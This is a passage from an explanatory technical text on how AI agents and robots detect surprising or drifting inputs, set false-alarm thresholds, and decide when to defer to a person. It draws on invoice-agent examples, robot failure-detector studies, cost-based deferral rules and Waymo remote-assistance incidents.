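The z-test's false alarms are to be expected, because a test with a 5 percent error rate was run again at every new score. In 16 of the 60 streams of assistant answers with a real change, it raised a false alarm before the change. Comparing the e-process with Page-Hinkley is more informative, because Li had used 60 unchanged streams to set Page-Hinkley's threshold and keep its false alarms near 10 percent, the same limit as for the e-process. The e-process needed no such streams, but it was slow, taking a median of 498 items to detect the switch in the assistant answers.

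Its guarantee is unusually secure because Li designed the random sampling. The monitor picks at random from 200 items that never change, and Li computed the original average over all of them, so the bets are fair. (This holds exactly only if an unchanged judge always gives the same item the same score.) An invoice agent can't choose its invoices at random, so it lacks this protection when it watches a supplier. But its owner could use the same idea to check the agent. If a language model computes the surprise scores, the owner could have it rescore a fixed set of old invoices every week. A shift in those scores would come from a change in the model, not the supplier.

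To tell whether the product or the judge has changed, the monitor needs enough checks in which the judge rescores human-rated items. When Li told the judge to grade more strictly, the monitor also raised alarms about the product. Li's rule blames the judge if the judge's alarm sounds before the product's alarm or within 300 items after it. On assistant answers, the rule correctly blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Another test used a simulated change, a waiting period of 50 items instead of 300, and only 50 human-rated items. The judge rescored one human-rated item after every 20 ordinary items. In that test, the monitor blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

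Li's alarm tracks a score that someone chose in advance. Zhou and colleagues wanted to detect changes in text and images without deciding beforehand what to look for. At each step, their monitor estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the data before that point from the data after it. It then bets that the next item will look like the newer data. The return on the bet is the classifier's score for the new item minus its average score on a calibration set of 30 ordinary items. The monitor can use a different classifier at every step because it always chooses the classifier before the new item arrives.

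They tested this on three kinds of data:

- restaurant reviews, where the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent
- bird photographs, where yellow bills rose from 17 to 64 percent in one test and white crowns from 30 to 95 percent in another
- clinicians' edits to notes written by an AI scribe at a San Francisco hospital system, before and after the vendor updated the model

On all three, monitors that learned what to look for detected the change sooner than monitors with a fixed target. One fixed monitor used a description of the real change in the reviews but was still slow, apparently because the description didn't match how the change appeared in the numerical representation of the text.

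In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions for the monitor to track, so its alarm comes with an explanation that would help a person decide what to do next. On the hospital notes, this version found that edits removing unneeded content had become less common, which agreed with what rheumatologists reported. Model fees cost a median of $13.59 per stream of notes. On the reviews, this version was faster than every other method except one that was given the true change, but on the hospital notes it was slower than a monitor using the numerical representation alone.

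Zhou and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee is weaker than Li's because they prove it only for a calibration set that grows without limit. In simulations, false alarms were as rare as promised in nearly every setting. The clear exception was a calibration set of 10 with a target of 10,000 steps between false alarms. Zhou and colleagues did not run the question-writing version on unchanged streams, but they argue that its design gives it the same control over false alarms as the versions they did test.

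### After the alarm

An alarm on a single invoice is a reason to hold that invoice, but a CUSUM alarm means that the agent's whole picture of the supplier may be wrong. The agent should then send every later invoice from that supplier to the clerk until someone has explained the change. Xie lists similar responses for language models, including human review, a fallback, recalibration and suspending a feature. Operators may also need to rebuild any guarantee they calibrated on the old data.

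When the alarm sounds at invoice 12, the agent has already paid eight invoices at the new price, which cost $840 more in total than at the old price. The clerk can ask for a small overcharge back. But if one wrong action in the series could be irreversible, a detector that needs nine of them to raise an alarm is not enough protection.

The agent also needs to be more sensitive to changes just after it restarts, in case the clerk's correction didn't work. A simple way to do this is to start S at 2.5, half the threshold, instead of at zero. According to the control-chart chapter, this cuts the average delay in detecting a $100 change from 10.4 invoices to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 invoices to 430.

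## Setting the alarm threshold, with tests on robots

The false-alarm figures for the invoice agent assume that ordinary amounts follow a bell curve. The surprise scores of a robot that folds rope follow no known curve, so its owner has to set the alarm threshold from recordings of runs that went well. (A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish.)

### Two kinds of calibration

Engineers use "calibration" for two things, and a system can have either without the other. Alarm calibration means setting the threshold so that the owner knows the false-alarm rate on normal data. Error calibration means making a score match the probability that the agent is wrong, so that, for example, 30 percent of payments with a score of 0.3 are mistakes.

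The invoice agent's threshold stops about 3 in every 1,000 normal invoices, but the owner can't tell from this false-alarm rate alone how many of the stopped invoices are wrong. At the same rate, nearly all the stopped invoices are genuine if a fraudster sends one large fake bill a year, but most are fake if the fraudster sends one a day.

Now suppose that 10 of 1,000 invoices are wrong. A score that gives every invoice a 1 percent chance of being wrong has perfect error calibration, but any threshold on it stops either all the invoices or none. Another score, also with perfect error calibration, gives 10 percent to a group of 100 invoices that includes all 10 wrong ones, and zero to the rest. A threshold of 5 percent stops that whole group, including 90 good invoices, which is a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent. The owner can't learn that rate without checking how normal invoices score.

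*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains small neural networks to score how likely a robot is to fail. One version adds a number between 0 and 1 at every step, so after 200 steps the score can be close to 200. The score can't be a probability, but an owner can still set a threshold on it with a known false-alarm rate.

The other version always gives a score between 0 and 1, but the score isn't the probability of failure, because the researchers weighted the training data so that successes and failures counted equally. If the robot fails 15 percent of the time overall, even a perfectly trained network would give a score of 0.5 to a run with a 15 percent chance of failure.

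### A threshold from 99 normal runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an owner with 99 normal runs would follow these steps:

1. Compute the surprise score at every step of every run.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run.
3. Sort these 99 maximum scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the 95th as the alarm threshold.
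5. In each new run, have the agent defer as soon as its score goes above the threshold.

If a new run is also normal, its maximum score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs. The top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. With n earlier runs and a false-alarm rate of α, the owner sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

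Using the maximum score makes the 5 percent false-alarm rate apply to the whole run, however many steps it has. If the owner instead set a separate 5 percent threshold for each step, and the scores at different steps were independent, about 92 percent of normal 50-step runs would set off an alarm.

A threshold set from too few runs can be unreliable. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) used 20 runs in *VLA-FAIL*. For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the formula then picks the highest of the 20 scores, so a single odd run can push the threshold up. They report that some detectors caught few failures on some tasks as a result. With 10 runs, the threshold would have to be the 11th score, which doesn't exist. An owner needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

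The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs the owner might have recorded. With 99 runs, the actual false-alarm rate of a particular threshold will be between about 2 and 9 percent nine times out of ten.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for robots. It limits the chance of an alarm on a new successful run under the same conditions as the recorded ones, but it doesn't cover how many failures the alarm will catch. A detector that scored each run with a random number would satisfy the guarantee and miss 95 percent of failures.

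The guarantee also requires exchangeability, as the conformal bets on data streams do, so it no longer holds when conditions change. If an owner records runs in an empty kitchen, the guarantee doesn't cover runs in a cluttered one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs and 1 percent of them are unfamiliar. The alarm catches 80 percent of the unfamiliar runs and sounds falsely on 5 percent of the others. That gives 80 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14 percent of alarms are real.

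| Situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Alarm catches every unfamiliar run | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate is 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10% of runs are unfamiliar | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% of runs are unfamiliar | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

When unfamiliar runs are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few unfamiliar runs. An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if it raises the probability that a run is unfamiliar from 1 percent to 14 percent. But a person who finds nothing wrong after six out of seven alarms may stop looking carefully.

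The last row matters for reading robot studies because researchers often make about half the test runs fail to get plenty of failures to study. A detector whose alarms are nearly always right in such a test may give mostly false alarms on a robot that rarely fails.

### Does unfamiliarity predict failure?

An agent may handle an unfamiliar situation well. Römer and colleagues tested how often this happens on robots trained to imitate demonstrations. Their three simulated tasks were pushing blocks into boxes of the same color, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into position. In many runs they changed the scene, for instance by resizing the blocks or moving the target.

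The changes made failure more likely, but many runs still succeeded. The last two columns below give results, calculated from the number of runs of each kind, for a hypothetical alarm that sounds on every changed scene and never on an unchanged one.

| Task | Success, unchanged scenes | Success, changed scenes | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89% | 57% | 92% | 66% |
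| Stacking blocks | 60% | 36% | 83% | 64% |
| Pushing the T | 40% | 29% | 54% | 42% |

So a detector that identified changed scenes perfectly would still predict failure poorly, and on the third task it would do only slightly better than chance. Römer and colleagues also tested two real robots, one folding a rope into a pretzel and one pushing a chair under a table. Every test run had changed conditions, yet half the rope runs and two-thirds of the chair runs succeeded.

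Their detector, FIPER, therefore looks for two signs of trouble. The first is an unfamiliar observation. A neural network with fixed random settings turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to copy those numbers using only observations from successful runs. The second network copies less accurately when an observation is unfamiliar, so its error serves as a surprise score. Both networks use features that the robot's own program extracts from camera images, and this extraction filters out some irrelevant visual changes.

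The other sign is uncertainty about what to do. At each decision, the robot generates a batch of possible movement plans, and FIPER uses entropy to measure how scattered they are. Entropy stays fairly low if the plans form a few tight groups, and rises if they are spread everywhere. A simple measure of spread would be misleading because it would be high when half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, even though both routes are fine.

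FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. The averages over all five tasks were:

| Alarm sounds for | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar observations alone | 89% | 55% |
| Uncertain actions alone | 92% | 44% |
| Both together | 92% | 35% |

Requiring both signs reduced false alarms without missing more failures, but the alarm came later. In failed runs, it sounded after 30 percent of the maximum run length on average, compared with 18 percent when unfamiliarity alone triggered it.

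The averages make the case for combining the signs look stronger than it is. In the three simulated tasks, the combination was at most one percentage point more accurate than action uncertainty alone. Nearly all the benefit came from the two real tasks, which had only 20 test runs each. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window and type of threshold by its results on these same tasks, which biases all the figures somewhat in the methods' favor.

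Interrupting 35 percent of successful runs is far above the false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent the researchers aimed for. The best-scoring thresholds were set separately for each step, and thresholds of this kind carry no guarantee. With a threshold based on maximum scores, the combined alarm interrupted 13 percent of successful runs but caught only 59 percent of failures. Even 13 percent is above the target, mainly because the test included changed scenes. The researchers also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold, which violates an assumption of their proof.

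### Comparing each plan with the next

Surprise can also come from a robot's own behavior, when its earlier plan fails to predict its later one. Many robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. The end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one, so a monitor can compare them.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a system that includes such a monitor, called STAC. STAC generates many possible plans at each decision and measures how much the overlapping parts differ from one decision to the next. It is meant for erratic failures, in which the robot keeps changing course. For failures in which the robot moves smoothly, such as repeating a useless movement, Sentinel has a second monitor, a vision-language model that answers questions about video of the robot to check whether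 the task is progressing.

STAC did worse than FIPER when Römer and colleagues compared them. It caught 52 percent of failures and interrupted 17 percent of successful runs. When the robot sorted blocks, STAC caught only 9 percent of failures. They attribute this to the robot often having several good options, such as different blocks it could push first. Its possible plans cover all of these options until it commits to one, and then the plans suddenly change even though nothing has gone wrong.

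STAC also adds up its score over the whole run, which can make a detector look better than it is. Failed runs often last until time runs out, while successful ones end early, so failed runs have more time to build up a high total. Gu and colleagues point out that in such a test, elapsed time alone would identify failures perfectly. For the benchmark with this problem, they compared the scores of all runs of a task at the same time limit.

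Seligmann and colleagues built a comparison of plans that needs less computation. Their score uses only the plan the robot follows and the one that replaces it. It divides the difference between them by the speed of the planned movement, because a gap of a centimeter matters more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. It also averages over recent decisions, since an occasional change of plan is normal.

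Their detector, VLA-FAIL, combines this with a measure of unfamiliarity, which is the distance between the robot's internal features and their average in the training data, scaled by how much those features normally vary. This extends the invoice agent's score, which was in standard deviations, to thousands of numbers at once. Unlike FIPER, VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is high.

The researchers tested it on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each of two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. To avoid depending on one threshold, they averaged the share of alarms that were real over thresholds that catch from few to all of the failures. A perfect detector would score 1.

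With π0.5, the plan comparison alone averaged 0.83 over the six tasks, the unfamiliarity score alone 0.72 and the combination 0.77. With X-VLA, the combination and the plan comparison both scored about 0.94, and the unfamiliarity score 0.91. Seligmann and colleagues favor the combination because each score does badly on some tasks, and the unfamiliarity score often gives an earlier warning. But their results, like FIPER's, show that signs of trouble in a robot's actions predict failure better than unfamiliar observations do.

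The choice between "both" and "either" also affects the guarantee. If two alarms each have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, both will sound on at most 5 percent of normal runs, but at least one may sound on up to 10 percent. To keep an either-or alarm within 5 percent, an owner can set each of the two alarms to 2.5 percent. FIPER's either-or version with a maximum-score threshold caught 93 percent of failures but interrupted 57 percent of successful runs. That trade-off might be acceptable for a robot that could injure someone.

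Neither score in VLA-FAIL detects when a robot confidently stops too early or consistently ignores part of its instruction, if its features look ordinary. Sentinel's video monitor could help with those failures, but it is slower and can detect a mistake only after it happens.

### Learning from failed runs

The detectors described so far learn only from successful runs. SAFE also learns from failures, so its output is a failure score rather than a surprise score. It uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model and takes less than a millisecond per decision.

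Gu and colleagues tested the detector on tasks it had not been trained on. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on a real robot arm for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a door, unfolding a cloth and putting a marker in a cup. They trained the detector on ten tasks and held back three, repeating this with five different splits. Their main measure was the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where guessing gives 50 percent.

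The better version of SAFE scored 87 percent on the ten training tasks and 64 percent on the three new ones. That was still the best result on the new tasks among the methods compared. Two established novelty detectors, adapted to also use the failed runs, scored 46 and 52 percent. In simulation, SAFE averaged 78 percent on new tasks.

The drop to 64 percent is a problem for deference because an agent most needs a reliable alarm on unfamiliar tasks. A detector that learns from examples of failure can still encounter failures unlike those examples. Its alarm thresholds can also be unreliable on new tasks. Gu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful runs of the training tasks, then applied them to new ones. In three of five benchmarks, the false alarm rate was higher than the one they had chosen.

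In one simulated benchmark, SAFE flagged 40 percent of failures after the first step, before the robot had done much wrong. SAFE's score may partly measure how hard the starting scene is, which would be useful for deciding whether to begin the task.

### When conditions change after calibration

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated SAFE on ordinary runs, then tested it with clutter, unfamiliar objects, different lighting, new starting positions and new tasks.

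To fix this, they added runs with altered conditions. They placed a soft toy or a marker in the scene as a distraction, changed the background or reworded the instruction, and had the robot try the task again. They used these runs to train the detector, set its threshold, or both.

The table gives their F1 scores on a real robot with two control models, π0 and π0-FAST. A detector's F1 score is high if it catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. Each score is an average over nine settings of the false-alarm rate, from 10 to 90 percent.

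| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, altered runs added to calibration | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, altered runs added to training | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFE, altered runs added to both | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The altered runs helped, but with π0 every version scored worse than always predicting failure, which amounts to handing every run to a person. Always predicting failure scores well here because about 58 percent of the π0 test runs failed.

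Adding altered runs only to the calibration data barely changed the F1 score. Moving a threshold can't help much if successful and failed runs have similar scores. The researchers also measured how many failures the detector catches as false alarms increase. For π0, this measure was higher when they added the runs only to the calibration data than when they added them only to the training data, and it was highest when they added them to both. Adding the runs to both is therefore the sensible default.

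The method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee. Its thresholds are reliable only insofar as the altered runs resemble the conditions the robot will meet. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that performance may still fall under other kinds of change. Similarly, the owner of an invoice agent could include December's higher bills in the calibration data, but not a change nobody foresaw.

### Trusting the prediction instead

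An agent can instead ignore a surprising observation and keep acting. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) built such an agent for simulated driving and navigation in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. It has a world model, a learned program that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change after each action.

The agent measures Bayesian surprise as the divergence between the world model's prediction and the belief inferred after seeing the sensor data, with the inferred belief as the first argument. If the agent has several sensors, it looks for a group of them that gives low surprise and ignores the rest. The researchers prepared it for this by switching off random sensors during training.

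If the agent has only one sensor, it checks how well the world model can reconstruct the image. When the error is above a threshold, the agent rejects the image and acts on its own prediction of what comes next.

The researchers corrupted the sensors with glare, blocked views, jitter, delays and random noise. In driving tests with up to five failed sensors, the agent kept earning high rewards by switching to the sensors that still worked. With one type of random noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that noise. But at least one sensor was always clean, and every surprise the researchers added was a fault in the data rather than a real event.

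This response is dangerous if the surprise comes from a real change in the world. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and only one camera has a clear view. That camera's image conflicts with the world model's prediction of an empty road, so leaving the camera out gives the lowest surprise. The agent would drive on because it had discarded the one correct observation. Zollicoffer and colleagues list new kinds of objects, along with noise and transmission errors, among the things that can disrupt an agent, but a driver should not ignore a new kind of object.

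An agent can reasonably rely on its prediction if the fault is in the sensor rather than the world, other working sensors cover the same area, and the gap in its data is short. Predictions get worse with every step the agent doesn't check against new data. A car whose camera is blinded by glare for a tenth of a second can safely continue along its predicted path, and braking hard might be worse.

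Comparing independent sources can help an agent tell a faulty sensor from a real change. If a scanned invoice shows $1,840 but the supplier's electronic record of it shows $1,040, the scanner has probably misread a digit, and the agent can use the electronic record. If both show $1,840, the amount is real and the agent should ask the clerk. An agent with only one source can't make this check. It should rely on its own prediction for only a few steps, and only while it can still stop safely, then defer if the surprise continues.

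## When asking a person is worth its cost

An alarm is a reason to stop, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. Asking a clerk takes up the clerk's time, and the clerk may give a wrong answer. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to make a mistake by itself and how bad that mistake would be.

### Four ways to defer

| Form of deference | When it is possible | Invoice agent | Driverless car |
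|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Leaving the task undone does little harm for now | Leaves the invoice unpaid | Declines a trip into a flooded district |
| Ask a question | The agent can wait safely and knows what to ask | Asks the clerk whether the price has changed | Stops and asks whether a bus has its signals on |
| Hand over control | A person is ready and can see enough to decide | Gives the clerk the whole invoice | Returns the steering to a driver |
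| Fall back to a safe state | The agent can reach a safe state without help | Freezes all payments to the supplier | Pulls over and parks |

Abstaining works only before an agent acts, but some language-model agents act first and abstain afterward. A car moving at highway speed can't abstain from driving, so it needs a safe state it can reach by itself.

To ask a useful question, the agent needs some idea of what is wrong. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for $1,340 with a new bank account number. An agent that notices only the amount asks the clerk whether $1,340 is right. The clerk remembers a large order and says yes, and the money goes to the fraudster. If the agent shows the clerk the whole invoice instead, the clerk might notice the new account number.

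Engineers often combine these forms. Waymo's driverless taxis can pull over, and they also send questions to the company's remote staff, who advise the cars without directly controlling them, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when a pattern-recognition program should use its reject option. Suppose a mistake costs 100 and rejecting a case costs 2, in the same units. If the agent's best choice is wrong with probability e, acting costs 100 × e on average, while rejecting always costs 2. The agent should therefore reject when e is above 2 percent. In general:

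reject when e > cost of rejecting / cost of a mistake

The agent only needs to know whether e is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a program that chooses between two labels, where the penalty for rejecting is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake. The program should answer whenever its best label has a probability above 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent that has only a surprise score can therefore use it even if it isn't a probability, as long as it separates the cases above the threshold from those below it.

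The costs can differ from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies in this way. Holding an invoice costs more if a late fee is due tomorrow, so the agent should accept a higher risk of error before it holds the payment. A mistake on a $10,000 invoice also costs more than one on a $100 invoice. Setting one alarm threshold for all invoices is simpler, but the owner loses some of the benefit of adjusting to each case.

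### A helper who can be wrong

Chow's rule assumes that rejecting a case has a known, fixed cost. But if the clerk decides the rejected cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong, asking costs 2 for the clerk's time plus 0.05 × 100 for the clerk's mistakes, or 7 in total. The agent should ask only when its own error probability is above 7 percent:

ask when e > person's error probability + cost of asking / cost of a mistake

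An agent with a 10 percent chance of error saves 3 on average by asking. One with a 5 percent chance loses 2.

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the rule in this form, separating the expert's expected loss from the cost of calling the expert. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert a cost with the same two parts, which lets an agent choose whom to ask. If an accountant costs 5 to consult but errs only 1 percent of the time, asking the accountant costs 6 in total, less than the clerk's 7.

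Raising the stakes lowers the threshold, but never below the clerk's own error rate of 5 percent. If a mistake costs 10,000 and asking still costs 2, the threshold is 5.02 percent. Asking someone who is more likely to be wrong than the agent is therefore never justified, however high the stakes.

A safe fallback is valuable in such cases. Suppose a forged invoice is so convincing that the agent has a 30 percent chance of misjudging it and the clerk has a 29 percent chance. Acting costs 30 on average and asking costs 31. If freezing the payment until someone phones the supplier costs 10, the agent should freeze it.

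The rule should use the person's error rate on this kind of case at this time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability changes. If the clerk errs on 5 percent of cases in the morning but 12 percent at the end of a long day, the threshold for asking rises from 7 to 14 percent. An agent with a 10 percent chance of error should then ask in the morning but not in the evening. If the invoice can wait overnight with little harm, the agent should hold it until morning and ask then.

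### What a surprise score has to predict

Surprise doesn't appear anywhere in these rules. It is useful only as evidence about e, and how good that evidence is depends on the work. An owner can find out by checking a sample of past invoices at every level of surprise, including the ordinary ones. The results for two suppliers might look like this:

| Surprise score, in standard deviations | Supplier A: invoices the agent would get wrong | Supplier B: invoices the agent would get wrong |
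|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2 to 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 3 to 4 | 15% | 3% |
| Above 4 | 40% | 4% |

For supplier A, a threshold of 3 standard deviations is right because the agent's error rate rises above 7 percent at that point. Supplier B often fills large, genuine orders and sometimes bills twice for a normal-sized order, so the agent should ask about B's ordinary invoices and pay the surprising ones. This is the opposite of surprise-driven deference.

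If surprise does predict error, asking can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. In the earlier example, where only 14 percent of alarms were real, asking would be worthwhile if every real alarm meant a mistake, since 14 percent is above the break-even rate of 7 percent. If only half of them did, the agent would roughly break even.

The agent's estimate of e can also be wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that when one model can pass a case to another, the loss from wrongly deferring or failing to defer grows with the gap between the two models' error probabilities. In the clerk example, paying without asking loses an average of 1 compared with asking if the agent's true error probability is 8 percent, and 43 if it is 50 percent. An owner should therefore worry less about rough estimates near the threshold than about cases where the agent is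 confident and wrong.

### A guarantee for an agent that asks

In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may have no past cases to estimate e from. The proof by Plaut and colleagues uses distance from known situations instead.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two irreversible actions with no evidence about which is the good one. Suppose one leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0. Over a million steps, an agent that guesses loses about 500,000 in reward on average, and it could avoid that loss by asking a mentor one question.

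In the real world, an agent never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it also has to apply old answers to new situations. Local generalization puts a limit on the risk of doing this. Let s be the current situation and s′ an earlier one, both described by lists of numbers. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying what the mentor did in s′, instead of what the mentor would do in s, changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most:

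L × distance between s and s′

The constant L reflects how quickly old answers become unreliable. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, copying the old answer adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

One of their examples is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters probably carry similar cancer risks, so an answer about one applies to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, describing spots only by size would break the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart.

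At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It works out what its default program would do. The default program is an ordinary learner that tries to predict the mentor's actions.
2. It searches its list of earlier unfamiliar situations for those where the mentor took that same action, and finds the nearest one.
3. If the nearest one is farther away than a fixed distance, ε (epsilon), or there isn't one, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and adds the situation to the list.
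4. Otherwise, it takes the default action.
5. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, so that the default program keeps learning.

The second step counts only past situations with the same action that the default program wants to take. Suppose the program wants to pay an invoice for $1,250, and ε is one standard deviation, or $100. The clerk once refused to pay an invoice for $1,240, and the nearest invoice that the clerk approved was for $1,100. The refused invoice is only $10 away, but it is no evidence that paying is safe. The nearest approved invoice is $150 away, which is more than ε, so the agent asks.

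This rule limits both the risk and the number of questions. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has already chosen the same action in a situation within a distance of ε. A mistake by the default program therefore adds at most L × ε to the risk, and the default program makes a limited number of mistakes. The number of questions about unfamiliar situations is also limited. If the mentor's answer matches the default action, the new situation is more than ε from every earlier one where the mentor chose that action, and only a limited number of situations that far apart fit into a bounded space. If the answer differs, the default program was about to make one of its limited number of mistakes.

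A smaller ε makes the agent safer but also makes it ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. Longer tasks therefore get a smaller ε, and the total added risk of catastrophe shrinks toward zero as T grows. The proof also shows that an agent that avoids catastrophe about as well as its mentor earns nearly as much reward, because the two stay in similar situations.

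The theorem says that the number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow at most about as fast as:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is always below 1, but with many dimensions it is only just below 1. Ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Share of steps in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 0.6% |
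| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 90% |

To halve the share of steps on which it asks a question, an agent needs 64 times as many steps in 2 dimensions and about 4 million times as many in 10. The agent may have to ask about each part of the space, and the number of parts grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 10 divisions on each side has 100 cells in 2 dimensions and 10 billion in 10.

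These are worst-case growth rates, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. The agent in the proof starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving it data in advance would help considerably. Still, the theorem doesn't show that a robot with a camera could soon stop asking for help.

### Distances and mentors in practice

The agent must measure the distance to its nearest relevant situation perfectly, though it doesn't need to know L or have a complete map of which situations are alike. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has built.

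The proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation. For an agent that records only amounts, a $1,000 invoice with a fraudster's bank account is at distance zero from a genuine $1,000 invoice that the clerk approved, so under the rule, the agent pays it. Adding the account number, date and order quantity to the description would help, but each adds a dimension and may lead the agent to ask more questions.

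The proof also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy and reports it correctly whenever the agent asks. A clerk who is careless on Friday afternoons doesn't meet this condition, and one of Waymo's remote staff didn't either.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

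The car asked the right question and waited in a safe place, but it acted on a wrong answer. An agent can guard against this by treating the answer as evidence. Suppose a car is 95 percent sure that a bus has its signals on, and remote staff give the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the probability that the signals are on to 50 percent, which is still far too high for the car to drive past. It should ask someone else or keep waiting.

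Senator Markey's office investigated seven operators of driverless cars and reported that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office cited the NTSB's investigation as a reason to doubt that claim.

### When many agents ask at once

A surprising event often affects many agents at once, and their requests can overwhelm the people who answer. In December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, and their requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

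Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time, and Axios puts the fleet at about 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 people can handle 140 a minute, which is plenty if each car asks once an hour. But if half the fleet asks at the same moment, the last car waits almost 11 minutes. The connection's median one-way delay is at most a quarter of a second, so nearly all of the wait would come from the shortage of people.

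The penalty for asking therefore rises with the length of the queue instead of staying fixed at 2, and an agent that knows the expected wait can include it in its decision. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

Stopping can also create a hazard when hundreds of cars do it at once, even if it would be safe for one car. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first.

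Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park. It has since begun sending them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Sending the whole fleet the cause of the surprise at once reduces the number of questions, but it also removes some human checks.

### How people respond to alarms

Even without a queue, a person needs time to understand the situation. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been reading took longer. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in 25.7 seconds. In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers who had taken back the wheel needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. An agent that hands over control must notice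 a problem well before it becomes dangerous, or be able to reach a safe state if the person isn't ready.

People also become slower and less careful when alarms are frequent. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million patient monitor alarms in one month in intensive care units with 77 beds. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. They reviewed more than 12,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent false.

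Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that 87 percent of alarms in intensive care, and 99 percent on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses who had received more of these alarms in the previous two hours responded more slowly to the next one.

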